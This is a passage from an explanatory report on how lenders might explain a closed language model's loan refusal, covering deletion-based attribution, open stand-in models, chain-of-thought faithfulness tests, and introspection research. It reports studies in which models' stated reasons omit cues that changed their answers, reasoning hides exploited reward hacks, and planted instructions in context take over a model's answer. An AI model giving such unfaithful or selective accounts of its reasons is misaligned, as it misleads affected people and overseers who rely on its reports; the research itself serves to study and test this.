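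The result also depends on how the test measures success. When Rezaee and colleagues instead measured it by the log-probability of the original statement, matching similar wording scored 0.725 for both models, while their method scored 0.124 and 0.204. They prefer the first measure because log-probability rewards copied phrases. But the model was meant to restate the listed facts in this task, so similar wording is a good clue to a statement's source.

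Both models in the table are open. For GPT-4o mini, the only closed model the researchers explained, they checked whether the tool's choices agreed with those of other language models. The tool's top-ranked sentence was among Gemini 2.5 Flash's highest-rated ones 75 percent of the time. This agreement makes the tool's choices plausible, but it doesn't show that those sentences affected GPT-4o mini's answers, since the tool and Gemini could both have picked sentences that should have mattered but didn't.

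This is a serious weakness when explaining a refusal. Suppose the closed model refuses the applicant because of her postcode but gives her irregular income as the reason. The energy-based method selects sentences that fit the written answer, so it will probably choose the one about her income. RoPE-LIME could make the same mistake, because removing the income sentence may make the answer improbable under its small model, while removing the postcode may have no effect. Deleting the postcode and querying the closed model again could reveal the real reason, but both methods are designed to avoid that query.

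### Which sentence mattered, and how the model used it

A tool that queries the model itself can find causes that a reader would miss. Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted instructions in the context meant to take over the model's answer, and ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95 percent of the time. Such a tool can also find a sentence that the model misread. If the report states that the applicant's income was irregular until 2023 and the model writes that it is irregular now, no sentence supports the claim, but ablation can still identify the sentence that caused it.

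A low score is harder to interpret because, as with citations, a sentence can support an answer without having influenced it. For example, if the model already learned in training that the central bank has raised interest rates, deleting a sentence with this fact from the prompt has little effect on the answer, so the sentence gets a low score.

Scores can also be low because one part of an answer follows from another. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that states a person's year of birth and then his age. When the tool explains the age, it keeps the earlier statement in place, so the model can still work out the age after the tool deletes the year from the context. The same could happen with a loan decision that follows several paragraphs of written reasoning. If the tool keeps those paragraphs fixed, the report may seem to have had no influence on the decision.

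Even a correct attribution doesn't show why the sentence led to the refusal. Suppose deleting "She has been self-employed since 2022" turns the refusal into an approval. The model may have treated two or three years of accounts as too few, or it may refuse anyone who is self-employed. The sentence would get the same score in both cases. The lender could change 2022 to 2005 and see whether the model still refuses. That would help separate these two explanations, but other rules could still fit all the answers the lender had collected.

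## Can an open model explain a closed one?

A lender can't look inside the closed model that read the applicant's report, but it can download an open model, give it the same reports and compare the decisions. If the two models nearly always agree, the lender might use the open one as a stand-in. It could then delete sentences, read every probability and inspect the network's internals without paying the vendor for another query. To apply the results to the closed model, it would have to assume that both models decide for the same reasons. RoPE-LIME, which scores a closed model's answer with a small open model, depends on the same assumption.

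The assumption can fail because different reasons can lead to the same answer. One model might refuse the applicant because of her irregular income and another because of her postcode. *ABLE* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two language models that give the same answer to a question but rely on different parts of it. Chlenski and colleagues at Meta measured how closely models' reasons match when the models give the same answer.

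### Why the difference between two log-probabilities is useful

To compare models, the researchers needed a number that they could get from an open model and from an API. Just before a language model produces a token, its last layer holds a list of numbers, z. Every token t in the vocabulary has a list of its own, u_t. The model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, written z·u_t, to give the token a score. It then converts the scores into probabilities:

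P(t) = exp(z·u_t) / Σ_s exp(z·u_s)

Taking logarithms gives

log P(t) = z·u_t − C

Here C is the logarithm of the sum over the whole vocabulary. The APIs in the study returned only the 19 most likely tokens, which isn't enough to calculate C. But C is the same for every token, so it disappears when one log-probability is subtracted from another:

log P(true) − log P(false) = z·(u_true − u_false) = z·v

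These are the same log-odds as in the earlier choice between "refuse" and "approve". An outsider can use them to measure how far the model's internal state points in the direction v, which separates "true" from "false".

Suppose z is (2, 1) and v is (1, 1.5), so the log-odds are 2 + 1.5 = 3.5. If deleting a sentence changes z to (0.5, 1), the log-odds fall to 2, so the sentence's attribution is 1.5. If deleting another sentence changes z to (0.5, 2), the log-odds are still 3.5 and the attribution is zero, although z has moved further. An attribution therefore depends on how far the deletion moves the internal state along v.

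Chlenski and colleagues define two measures of agreement between a pair of models:

prediction fidelity = r² between their log-odds, over all prompts

attribution fidelity = r² between their attributions, over all deleted pieces of text

The squared correlation r² is 1 if a straight line converts one model's numbers exactly into the other's, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Differences in scale don't affect r², which is useful because GPT-4.1's log-odds can exceed 30 while those of a small Llama model stay below 10.

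### Agreement on answers and on reasons

The study covers eleven models from four families: four Llama models, four sizes of Qwen 2.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The researchers ran five on their own hardware and reached the other six through APIs. Three of those six are large Llama models with public weights, so only three of the eleven models are closed.

The main test was BoolQ, a set of true-or-false questions about short passages. The researchers deleted each sentence of 3,270 prompts in turn, including the instructions and the question, for a total of 27,516 deletions. They also deleted single words in a sample of 10,000 cases. The table gives the median r² over pairs of models.

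| What the models agree on | All 55 pairs | The 30 pairs of a local model and an API model |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 0.718 | 0.669 |
| Sentence attributions | 0.451 | 0.404 |
| Word attributions | 0.168 | 0.130 |

Two models' attributions could also agree for reasons unrelated to what the text says. For example, deleting the question tends to weaken any answer a model gives. To estimate this effect, the researchers shuffled one model's attributions among pieces of text with the same role and position, in prompts where the models had given the same pair of answers. The median r² was still 0.175, so more than a third of the 0.451 may have nothing to do with what the sentences say. For passage sentences alone, shuffling reduced r² from 0.404 to 0.017, so 0.404 is the better estimate of how much the models agree about evidence.

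Random variation limits how closely two models can agree. The researchers ran every model five times and found that even the noisiest pair, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, could have reached 0.913, so noise explains very little of the disagreement.

The other benchmarks were WinoGrande (choosing a word to fill a blank), ANLI (judging whether one statement follows from another) and RACE (multiple-choice reading comprehension). Across all the tests, prediction fidelity was higher than attribution fidelity in 360 of 385 comparisons.

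### Why the gap is smaller than it looks

In these results, models seem to agree more on answers than on reasons, partly because the questions mix true answers with false ones. Suppose two models give log-odds of around +5 when the answer is true and around −5 when it is false, with a standard deviation of 2 in each group. Even if their log-odds are unrelated within each group, r² over all the questions is about 0.74, because both models separate true from false. This doesn't raise r² for attributions, because each attribution is a difference between two log-odds for the same question, and the +5 or −5 cancels out.

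Chlenski and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison within each group:

| BoolQ prompts | Predictions | Sentence attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is true | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is false | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| True, and both models are right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| False, and both models are right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The gap mostly closes within one group, and it reverses when both models are right. The reversal occurs partly because keeping only correct answers narrows the range of log-odds, which tends to lower their correlation. Even so, models agree only moderately about which sentences matter, however strongly their predictions correlate.

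Agreement on answers is still a good way to choose between stand-ins. The pairs with the highest prediction fidelity were nearly always those with the highest attribution fidelity (a rank correlation of 0.94). A lender with five open models can sensibly pick the one whose answers best match the closed model's, but it can't conclude that the model's reasons also match well enough to put in a letter.

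### Which prompts a stand-in can explain

An average of 0.404 could mean that a stand-in is mediocre on every prompt, or good on some and poor on others. To find out, the researchers compared GPT-4o with its best open stand-in, Qwen 2.5-14B. For each prompt, they measured how much Qwen's answer weakened when they deleted the most important sentence from the passage. They call this the prompt's support, and they can calculate it without querying GPT-4o.

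In the third of prompts with the highest support, the sentence that most influenced Qwen also most influenced GPT-4o 82 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent in the rest. On the high-support prompts, guessing would have been right 29 percent of the time, and choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question 63 percent. Part of Qwen's success therefore came from cases that don't need a language model. The pattern was similar for all six API models, with match rates of 76 to 86 percent on high-support prompts and 43 to 53 percent on the others.

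Qwen's confidence couldn't be used in place of support, because higher confidence didn't come with a better match. Across the six API models, the typical match was 57 percent on the prompts where Qwen was most confident and 61 percent on the rest. A model can be highly confident in an answer that doesn't depend on any single sentence.

The method works much better for "true" answers than for "false" ones, because a passage usually states a "true" answer in one sentence, while a "false" answer often depends on what the passage leaves out. If a model refuses the applicant because her report never mentions a guarantor, deleting sentences one at a time can't reveal that reason in either model.

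A stand-in is also least reliable when the closed model makes a mistake, which is when the applicant most needs an explanation. On high-support prompts where an API model was wrong and Qwen was right, their top sentences matched 40 to 49 percent of the time. When both gave the same wrong answer, they matched 66 to 80 percent of the time.

### Attention patterns agree but explain little

An open stand-in also lets the lender look at attention, the weights that determine how much a language model draws on each earlier token as it processes text. People often treat these weights as a sign of which parts of the text matter most to the model's output. If attention patterns were similar across models and showed which sentences mattered, the lender could learn about the closed model by examining attention in the open one.

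Average attention to each sentence was similar across the five models that the researchers ran themselves, with a median r² of 0.904 between models. Even the smallest Qwen model, which was an outlier on predictions and attributions, attended to much the same text as the larger ones. But one model's attention explained almost none of the variation in another's attributions, with a median r² of 0.002.

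This comparison is somewhat unfair because attention is never negative. A sentence that pushes a model towards "true" and one that pushes it towards "false" can both receive a lot of attention, but their attributions have opposite signs. When the researchers ignored the signs, r² rose to 0.199. For passage sentences alone, it was 0.136, or 0.114 after they allowed for longer sentences receiving more attention. So attention gives some information about how much a sentence matters, but almost none about which answer it supports.

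The distance a deletion moves the internal state was a better guide. For passage sentences, this distance in one model explained 42.5% of the variation in the size of another model's attributions. The models matched much less closely on whether the movement was along v, with an r² of 0.137. Chlenski and colleagues call the overall pattern an "access-validity inversion" because attention requires a model's weights but looks much the same across models, while deletion needs only an API and directly tests what affects the answer. Their result covers only attention and a few related measurements, so other uses of the weights may reveal more.

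### Other studies of stand-ins

Rai, Kothari and colleagues (2025), in *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent*, found weak agreement even between closely related models. They trained three sizes of Llama-2 to judge whether one sentence follows from another and whether two questions mean the same thing. On the first task, the models were right 85 to 91 percent of the time. The researchers then used LIME and SHAP to find the three most important words in each input for each model, and measured the overlap between two models by dividing the number of shared words by the number of distinct words in the two lists combined.

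With LIME, the average overlap was between 0.17 and 0.21, about what two models would score if they always shared one word out of three. Picking words at random from a 25-word input would give about 0.08. With SHAP, the overlap ranged from 0.26 to 0.57. Since the same models look much more alike under SHAP, some of the disagreement probably comes from LIME itself. Running LIME twice on one model and comparing the words it picks would help test this.

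Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, they report that explanations from small open models can achieve over 90 percent of the fidelity of GPT-4o's own LIME and SHAP explanations, at up to 88 percent lower cost. Their system first tests an open model on up to 50 inputs from the task. It then uses that model only for inputs where both models give the same answer, and queries GPT-4o for the rest.

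These findings are compatible with the others because Liu and colleagues measure something different. They count how often the simple formula fitted to the small model correctly predicts GPT-4o's output on altered inputs. If GPT-4o gives the same answer to 900 of 1,000 altered prompts, a formula that always predicts that answer is right 90 percent of the time without identifying any important words. Two formulas can therefore both score well and still rank the words differently.

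Their practical test is more informative. They used explanations to decide which worked examples to remove from GPT-4o's prompts while keeping at least 90 percent of its performance. Averaged over eight tasks, they could remove 60.5 percent of the examples using GPT-4o's own explanations, 55.4 percent using the stand-in's, and 45.9 percent by deleting at random. The stand-in's explanations therefore gave about two-thirds of the improvement over random deletion that GPT-4o's own gave. That is good enough for shortening prompts, where a wrong choice does little harm, but a refusal letter that gives the wrong reason misleads the person who receives it.

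An open model may explain a closed one better if both come from the same family. When Wang and colleagues compared attributions from 239 open models, most models grouped by family, though some specialised models, such as two built for mathematics, were more similar to each other than to the rest of their families. The advantage was small in the Meta study, where median attribution fidelity on BoolQ was 0.489 within families and 0.439 across them.

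### Changed instructions, newer models and longer answers

Most of the evidence comes from deleting text, but Chlenski and colleagues also tried rewriting the instructions. They gave all eleven models the same ten alternative system prompts for 400 ANLI questions. Agreement on predictions rose from an average r² of 0.385 to 0.480, but agreement on how each prediction had shifted was only 0.092. Even GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, whose predictions agreed at 0.840, agreed on the shifts at only 0.095. So a lender can't rely on a stand-in to show how a vendor's hidden instructions affect the closed model.

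The study uses older closed models because the Claude and GPT-5 families return no log-probabilities. Results can also go out of date even when the model's name stays the same. Gemini gave identical outputs in all five repeat runs, but its attributions correlated at only 0.925 with those collected about two months earlier.

Longer answers are harder to compare. Rai and colleagues restricted their study to classification because two models asked to write freely produce different texts, which leaves no shared output to attribute. Liu and colleagues included short factual answers, using similarity in meaning to turn each one into a number. They again found fidelity above 90 percent of GPT-4o's own, but such answers are much simpler than several paragraphs of reasoning about a loan.

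For the 20-sentence report, the lender could use an open model as a stand-in to suggest a reason, then test that reason on the closed model. It would run the deletions on the stand-in, then query the closed model five times with the full report and five times without the sentence that the stand-in ranked first. This takes 10 queries instead of the 105 needed to test every sentence. If the refusals turn into approvals, the lender has direct evidence that the sentence mattered. If nothing changes, either the stand-in was wrong or the report repeats the fact elsewhere, and the lender has to test the other sentences. Even a successful test could miss a further cause, such as the applicant's postcode, that affects only the closed model.

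## Can a closed language model explain itself?

The lender could ask the language model why it refused the applicant, but the answer would be another output of the same black box and may not give the real reason. Getting a fluent answer takes one query, whereas testing each sentence of the report took 105.

### Reasons before and after the answer

The lender can ask for a reason after the refusal, or the model can write out its reasoning before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought. A chain of thought can influence the decision because a language model produces each token from all the text before it. A reason requested after the refusal can't have influenced it.

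Customers of the main closed models can't read the chain of thought. Anthropic's *Thinking*, part of its Claude documentation, says that no setting returns the raw text. Customers can get a summary written by a different model, but the newer Claude models omit it by default, and some may refuse to repeat their reasoning in the answer. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, written for GPT-5.5, and Google's Gemini documentation, those companies also offer summaries on request and hide the original. All three companies still charge for the full reasoning.

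Anthropic used to show more of its models' reasoning. According to its older guide *extended thinking*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models returned a summary. Users can still read the raw reasoning of open-weight models, including OpenAI's, as the company's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains.

The summary can omit a reason. If the chain of thought mentions the applicant's postcode once in several pages about her income, the summarising model might leave out the postcode. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, but customers can't compare them with the original.

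When the lender asks for a reason afterwards, the model may no longer have its chain of thought. In OpenAI's illustration of a conversation, the reasoning text disappears after each turn. Gemini models can access earlier reasoning only if the customer's software sends back an encrypted copy. Without that reasoning, the model has only the report and its own refusal to work from. If the lender bought a product that uses a second language model to write rationales, that model would also have only the report and the refusal.

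### Planting a cue

The standard test of a self-explanation plants a cue that the researchers know about and checks whether the explanation mentions it:

1. The researchers ask a question and record the answer.
2. They ask it again with a cue that points to a different answer.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switched to the answer the cue pointed to.
4. They count how many of the explanations acknowledge the cue.

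acknowledgment rate = switched answers whose explanation acknowledges the cue / all switched answers

For example, the lender could take a report that leads to an approval and add the sentence "The branch manager expects a refusal." If the model now refuses and cites only irregular income, its explanation omits what changed the decision.

According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They added cues to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, or worked examples in which the correct option always came in the same position. The cues changed models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention them.

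Anthropic's 2025 study "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" added six kinds of cue to multiple-choice questions. When a cue changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the cue 25 percent of the time, and that of the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Unfaithful chains of thought were longer than faithful ones, so length does not indicate faithfulness. When further training led models to exploit cues for a higher score, their chains of thought mentioned this less than 2 percent of the time.

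Young repeated the test on twelve open-weight models with 498 questions. The cues changed 10,276 answers. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each chain of thought relied on the cue, and a separate procedure searched for keywords and passed unclear cases to three other models.

| Cue in favour of a wrong answer | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the keyword procedure |
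|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden tags mark this answer as correct | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

Nearly every chain of thought mentions the professor, but Claude judged that only about half relied on his opinion. A chain of thought can pass a keyword search by mentioning a cue, even if it then argues for the same answer on other grounds.

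By Claude's judgement, acknowledgment rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent, nearly twice its rate in Anthropic's study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit cues, a looser standard for acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. A rate from one study is therefore a poor guide to how the same model would do with other cues. Young also ran each question only once without a cue, so some answers may have changed for reasons unrelated to the cue, and the explanations for those answers would be right to leave it out.

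Young's most important result for customers of closed models is that a rough keyword count found the cue in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young calls this suppression, but the prompts only told the models to choose an option, so a short answer didn't need to give reasons. Either way, a lender that saw only the answers would have missed most acknowledgments of the cue.

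### Cues that arrive through tools

Cues can also come from outside the prompt that a person types. The lender's agent calls other programs to open emails and bank statements, and any of these documents could sway it. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models evidence of a user's preferences, such as political views, then asked for advice on a question with two sides. They counted how often the chain of thought included an explicit decision to tailor the answer to the user.

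All 15 models stated this more often when the evidence was in the user's message than when a tool returned the same text, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also stated it more often after reading a plain summary of the preference than after reading the raw emails or browsing history. An agent that finds a manager's doubts in an email thread would therefore be in the situation where models disclosed least. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between messages and tools by at most 7 points.

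Some of the apparent omissions may not be real omissions. Depending on how the model received evidence about the user, 43 to 58 percent of its answers matched the user's preference, and with two sides to choose from, many could have matched by chance. Gema and colleagues excluded cases where the model took a firm position without any such evidence, but some of the remaining answers could still have matched by chance.

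### Incomplete or unfaithful?

A chain of thought that leaves out a cue may be incomplete without being false. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that any account in words must leave out much of a network's computation. They found that in some models, more than half of the chains of thought flagged as unfaithful by the cue test counted as faithful on other measures. Giving the models more computation when answering raised the share of chains that mentioned the cue to as much as 90 percent in some settings.

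This defence helps the refused applicant less. If the branch manager's opinion turned her approval into a refusal, a letter that mentions only her income misleads her, even if her income also counted. But the defence does show that a low acknowledgment rate is poor evidence that the rest of the reasoning is invented.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretation and needs separate verification, but they would keep using it for communication and monitoring. The reasoning text of some newer models is reportedly harder to monitor.

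### Predicting what the model will do next

Cue tests work only if the cue sways the model. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) expect models to stop being swayed by cues as they improve, but the models Young tested still switched to the suggested answer in 20 to 45 percent of cases on average. Mayne and colleagues prefer a test called counterfactual simulatability, which measures whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's answers to changed inputs. If the model says it refused the applicant because of her irregular income, a reader should be able to predict that it would approve her if the same report showed a regular income.

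*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes this from forward simulation, which means predicting the output for the original input. Forward simulation is too easy for a refusal letter, because an explanation such as "her income is irregular" already reveals the decision.

Mayne and colleagues used other language models as the readers. Each reader saw a question, the model's answer and a similar question, then predicted the model's second answer, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

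gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If readers are right 70 percent of the time without the explanation and 79 percent with it, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30 percent.

The test covered 18 models, including closed ones from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Most of the 7,000 question pairs came from tables similar to a loan file, which listed details such as a patient's symptoms or an employee's salary and commute. The two questions in a pair differed in at most two entries. Every model's explanations helped, with gains of 11 to 37 percent. The result held when the readers saw reasoning text instead of an explanation written for the user.

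The explanations still left most wrong predictions uncorrected, and random variation in the models' answers accounts for only part of this. For Qwen3-32B, the gain was 35.6 percent, while a reader who knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have achieved a gain of 77.8 percent.

Some explanations misled readers. In about 6 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the model, all five readers made the wrong prediction after seeing the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. A model that refuses an application could likewise cite a neutral rule that it would not apply to a different applicant.

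*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) ran a similar test with both people and language models as readers. Mayne and colleagues describe its findings as positive too.

### When the cause is unexpected

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result for behaviour that people wouldn't expect. An AI investigator searched models' responses for such behaviour, then edited the prompt to find the cause. In one case, the parameter names "max" and "min" led Gemma-3-27B to misstate the range of a function that generates random numbers. The model made this error in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

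When the researchers ran the same search on models that write a chain of thought, they found many behaviours whose cause was hard to predict even from the visible reasoning, and some of that reasoning was unfaithful. This is compatible with Mayne and colleagues' result. In a table of symptoms or salaries, the likely reasons are among the entries, so a sensible explanation will often name the right one. Few people would think to blame a parameter's name, and the model's explanation may not mention it either. Similarly, if an odd phrase in the report causes the refusal, the lender might get a plausible reason about income, and the applicant could not tell that it was wrong.

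Training can somewhat improve a model's ability to explain itself. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether a particular edit would change their behaviour, and the models also improved on new kinds of prompts. Training models to write explanations gave mixed results. The researchers also cite a training method that raised scores by 35 percentage points on cue tests but by only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions, so good results with planted cues may not carry over to loan reports.

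### What a model knows about itself

A self-explanation would be especially valuable if the model had information about itself that outsiders lack. Philosophers call this privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can notice without observing their own behaviour. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), Song and colleagues propose testing for privileged access by checking whether a model reports its own state better than another model can with the same outside information.

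This test can overturn an apparent success. Comsa and Shanahan, in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), use a looser definition of introspection that doesn't require privileged access. They report that, after writing a sentence, a model could identify its own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. But anyone who reads a wild sentence can guess that the temperature was high. *In-Context Neurofeedback* concludes from Song and colleagues' comparison that the model relied on such surface clues.

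Other comparisons reached different conclusions, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall results mixed. Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second to predict the first model's behaviour from examples. The first model did better, which suggests that it drew on information the examples didn't contain. But when Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical, a model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

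Mayne and colleagues tested for privileged access by replacing each self-explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The table shows how much readers' predictions improved on average.

| Model family | Its own explanations | Explanations from other families |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
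| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Self-explanations had a consistent advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, even over explanations from stronger models. Part of this advantage may come from the model's access to its own chain of thought, but the Gemma models, which don't write one, had an advantage too. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of introspection. The advantage is small, though. In the table, an outsider's explanation delivered 88 to 95 percent of the same gain. Most of a self-explanation's value seems to come from good guesses that another model could make.

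### Changing the internal state

Researchers with white-box access can test introspection more directly. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey added a pattern that represents a concept to the activations of Claude models and found that the models sometimes detected it. They could not have detected it from the prompt, because the change was inside the network. Lindsey also acknowledges that many self-reports are inaccurate, including models' descriptions of how they do arithmetic.

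Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object that a model could pass by detecting that something was unusual, without recognising that anyone had altered its internal state. To distinguish these, they added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open-weight models often reported these prompts as internal alterations, even when explicitly told to distinguish the two. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models Lindsey used, because outsiders cannot access those models' activations.

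They also re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels derived from their own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input text predicted the labels as well as the models did, so the models might have been relying on the text too.

Noticing an altered state is also very different from knowing which sentence in a report led to a refusal. In an experiment described by Singh and colleagues, Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make decisions using randomly chosen weights for different features, and the models then reported those weights accurately. This comes closer to what the lender needs, but Plunkett and colleagues note that the models may have stored the weights as facts about themselves during training. A model that recites its usual weights could give the same explanation even when something else had decided the refusal.

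## How much does an outside explanation reveal about a complex model?

A true explanation can fit models that behave very differently. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her current account. A bank refuses her a loan and tells her that a balance of $14,000 would have been enough. She plans to raise her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and reapply in two years.

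Suppose a bank refuses an applicant with a balance of $4,000 and tells her in a letter that it would have approved her at $14,000. The letter would be true if the bank used model A, which approves every balance from $14,000 up, or model B, which approves only balances from $14,000 to $14,200. She can't tell from the letter which model the bank uses, but if she comes back with $14,500, model A will approve her and model B will refuse her again.

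When she reapplies, she will also be 34 and have a higher income, but the letter only covers a 32-year-old who earns $50,000. If she advises a friend in a similar position to save the same $10,000, she is assuming that the model treats similar people alike.

### Measuring what an explanation rules out

In their 2025 paper, Günther and colleagues turned this problem into a definition. It starts with a set F of all the functions the model could be, given what the reader already knows. For example, the reader might know only that the model is a decision tree. The refusal narrows this set, and the explanation may narrow it further:

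F_predict = { g in F : g gives the applicant's file the same output }

F_explain = { g in F_predict : the same explanation also holds for g }

An explanation is non-trivial if it rules out at least one function. That is a low bar, so Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative only if the functions it leaves form a less complex set. They measure this with Rademacher complexity, which is a set's ability to fit random labels. Draw n people at random, toss a coin for each to label them "approve" (+1) or "refuse" (−1), and choose the function in the set that best matches the labels:

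R_n(F) = average of [ max over g in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ g(xᵢ) ]

Here σᵢ is the coin-toss label of person i, and the average is over random people and random labels. If the functions return only +1 or −1, a set that can match every labelling has complexity 1, and a set with a single function has complexity 0.

For the bank's letter, we can average the best match over the four ways of labelling two other people, with balances of $8,000 and $20,000. If the bank uses a single cut-off and approves everyone above it, the possible models can match three of the labellings perfectly, scoring 1 for each. None can approve the person with $8,000 and refuse the one with $20,000, so the best score for that labelling is 0. The average is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.75. The table repeats the calculation for what the applicant learns next.

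| What the model could be | She knows only that $4,000 fails | She learns that $14,000 passes | She learns that nothing closer than $14,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any single cut-off | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Any pattern of approvals | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

If the bank uses a single cut-off, the counterfactual gives some information about the model, and the nearest counterfactual identifies it exactly. If the bank could use any pattern, learning that the model approves $14,000 doesn't reveal its decisions about the other two people, but learning that it approves no closer amount reveals that it refuses $8,000.

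The same calculation isn't possible for a vendor's neural network. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) says that computing the exact Rademacher complexity of state-of-the-art deep models is infeasible. Günther and colleagues instead prove, for whole families of functions, whether an explanation lowers the complexity at all.

Their definition also shows a weakness in fidelity as a test of explanations. "We refused you because your score was too low" is perfectly faithful to the model, but it rules out only what the refusal had already ruled out. A plausible rationale that someone writes without consulting the model also rules out nothing further.

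### Results for gradients, counterfactuals, SHAP and anchors

The table shows what a reader has to know about the model before each kind of explanation becomes informative, according to Günther and colleagues.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (the slope of the score at the applicant's file) | Any differentiable function | The slope is limited and changes slowly |
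| Counterfactual that passes | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree's depth is limited, or the score changes at a limited rate and the letter gives the new score |
| Nearest counterfactual | – | Always, for the families they studied |
| SHAP | A tree of any depth | The tree's depth is limited |
| Anchor with precision below 1 | A tree of any depth | The tree's depth is limited |
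| Anchor with precision of exactly 1 | – | Always, even for trees of any depth |

The gradient result is the least surprising. Suppose a score rises by 0.01 for every $1,000 of balance but also ripples up and down by 0.001 every ten dollars. The ripple hardly affects anyone's score, yet its slope reaches 0.63 per $1,000, about sixty times the trend. The gradient at $4,000 therefore mostly reflects where the applicant is on the ripple. A LIME line fitted over several thousand dollars would average the ripple out, but one fitted very close to her file would not.

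A limit on how fast the slope can change solves this. If the slope at $4,000 is 0.02 per $1,000 and can change by at most 0.001 per additional $1,000, then raising the balance to $9,000 must raise the score by 0.0875 to 0.1125. A limit on how fast the score itself can change solves the same problem for counterfactuals. Suppose a balance of $16,000 scores 0.52, the threshold is 0.50, and the score can change by at most 0.01 per $1,000. Then every balance from $14,000 to $18,000 must pass if nothing else in the file changes.

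SHAP reveals little about a complex model, even though it averages the model's scores over much of the population. With 20 features, it gives 20 numbers that depend on over a million unknown averages, one for each combination of features. The most widely used version depends only on the model's overall average score and its scores for files that share at least one value with the applicant's. If features are continuous, a randomly drawn person almost never has exactly the same balance or income as the applicant, so a deep enough tree can treat such people in any way and still produce the applicant's SHAP values. A tree with at most three splits in a row has at most eight possible outcomes, so it has far less room to do this.

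This proof doesn't cover every loan file, because the SHAP argument as given depends on exact matches being rare, and many people share an age in whole years or a yes-or-no entry such as home ownership. Günther and colleagues say that many of their results hold under weaker assumptions.

SHAP can be exactly right and still uninformative. In an additive model, which sums a separate function of each feature, SHAP recovers each feature's contribution. But if those functions can jump arbitrarily between nearby values, knowing the contribution of a $4,000 balance places no limit on the contribution of a $4,100 balance.

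Correlated features create another gap. In one of the paper's examples, two features always have the same value in real data. Changing the model's outputs for cases where they differ can change the SHAP values without changing any real person's result. A dishonest vendor could exploit this, but it can also happen by accident.

### Worst-case functions and trained models

A theorem about every possible function covers many that no bank would use. Vendors train their models on data, often with settings that favour smooth or shallow functions, and model B looks contrived by comparison. The theorems show that the applicant can't rule out model B from the letter, but they don't estimate how often real models behave like it.

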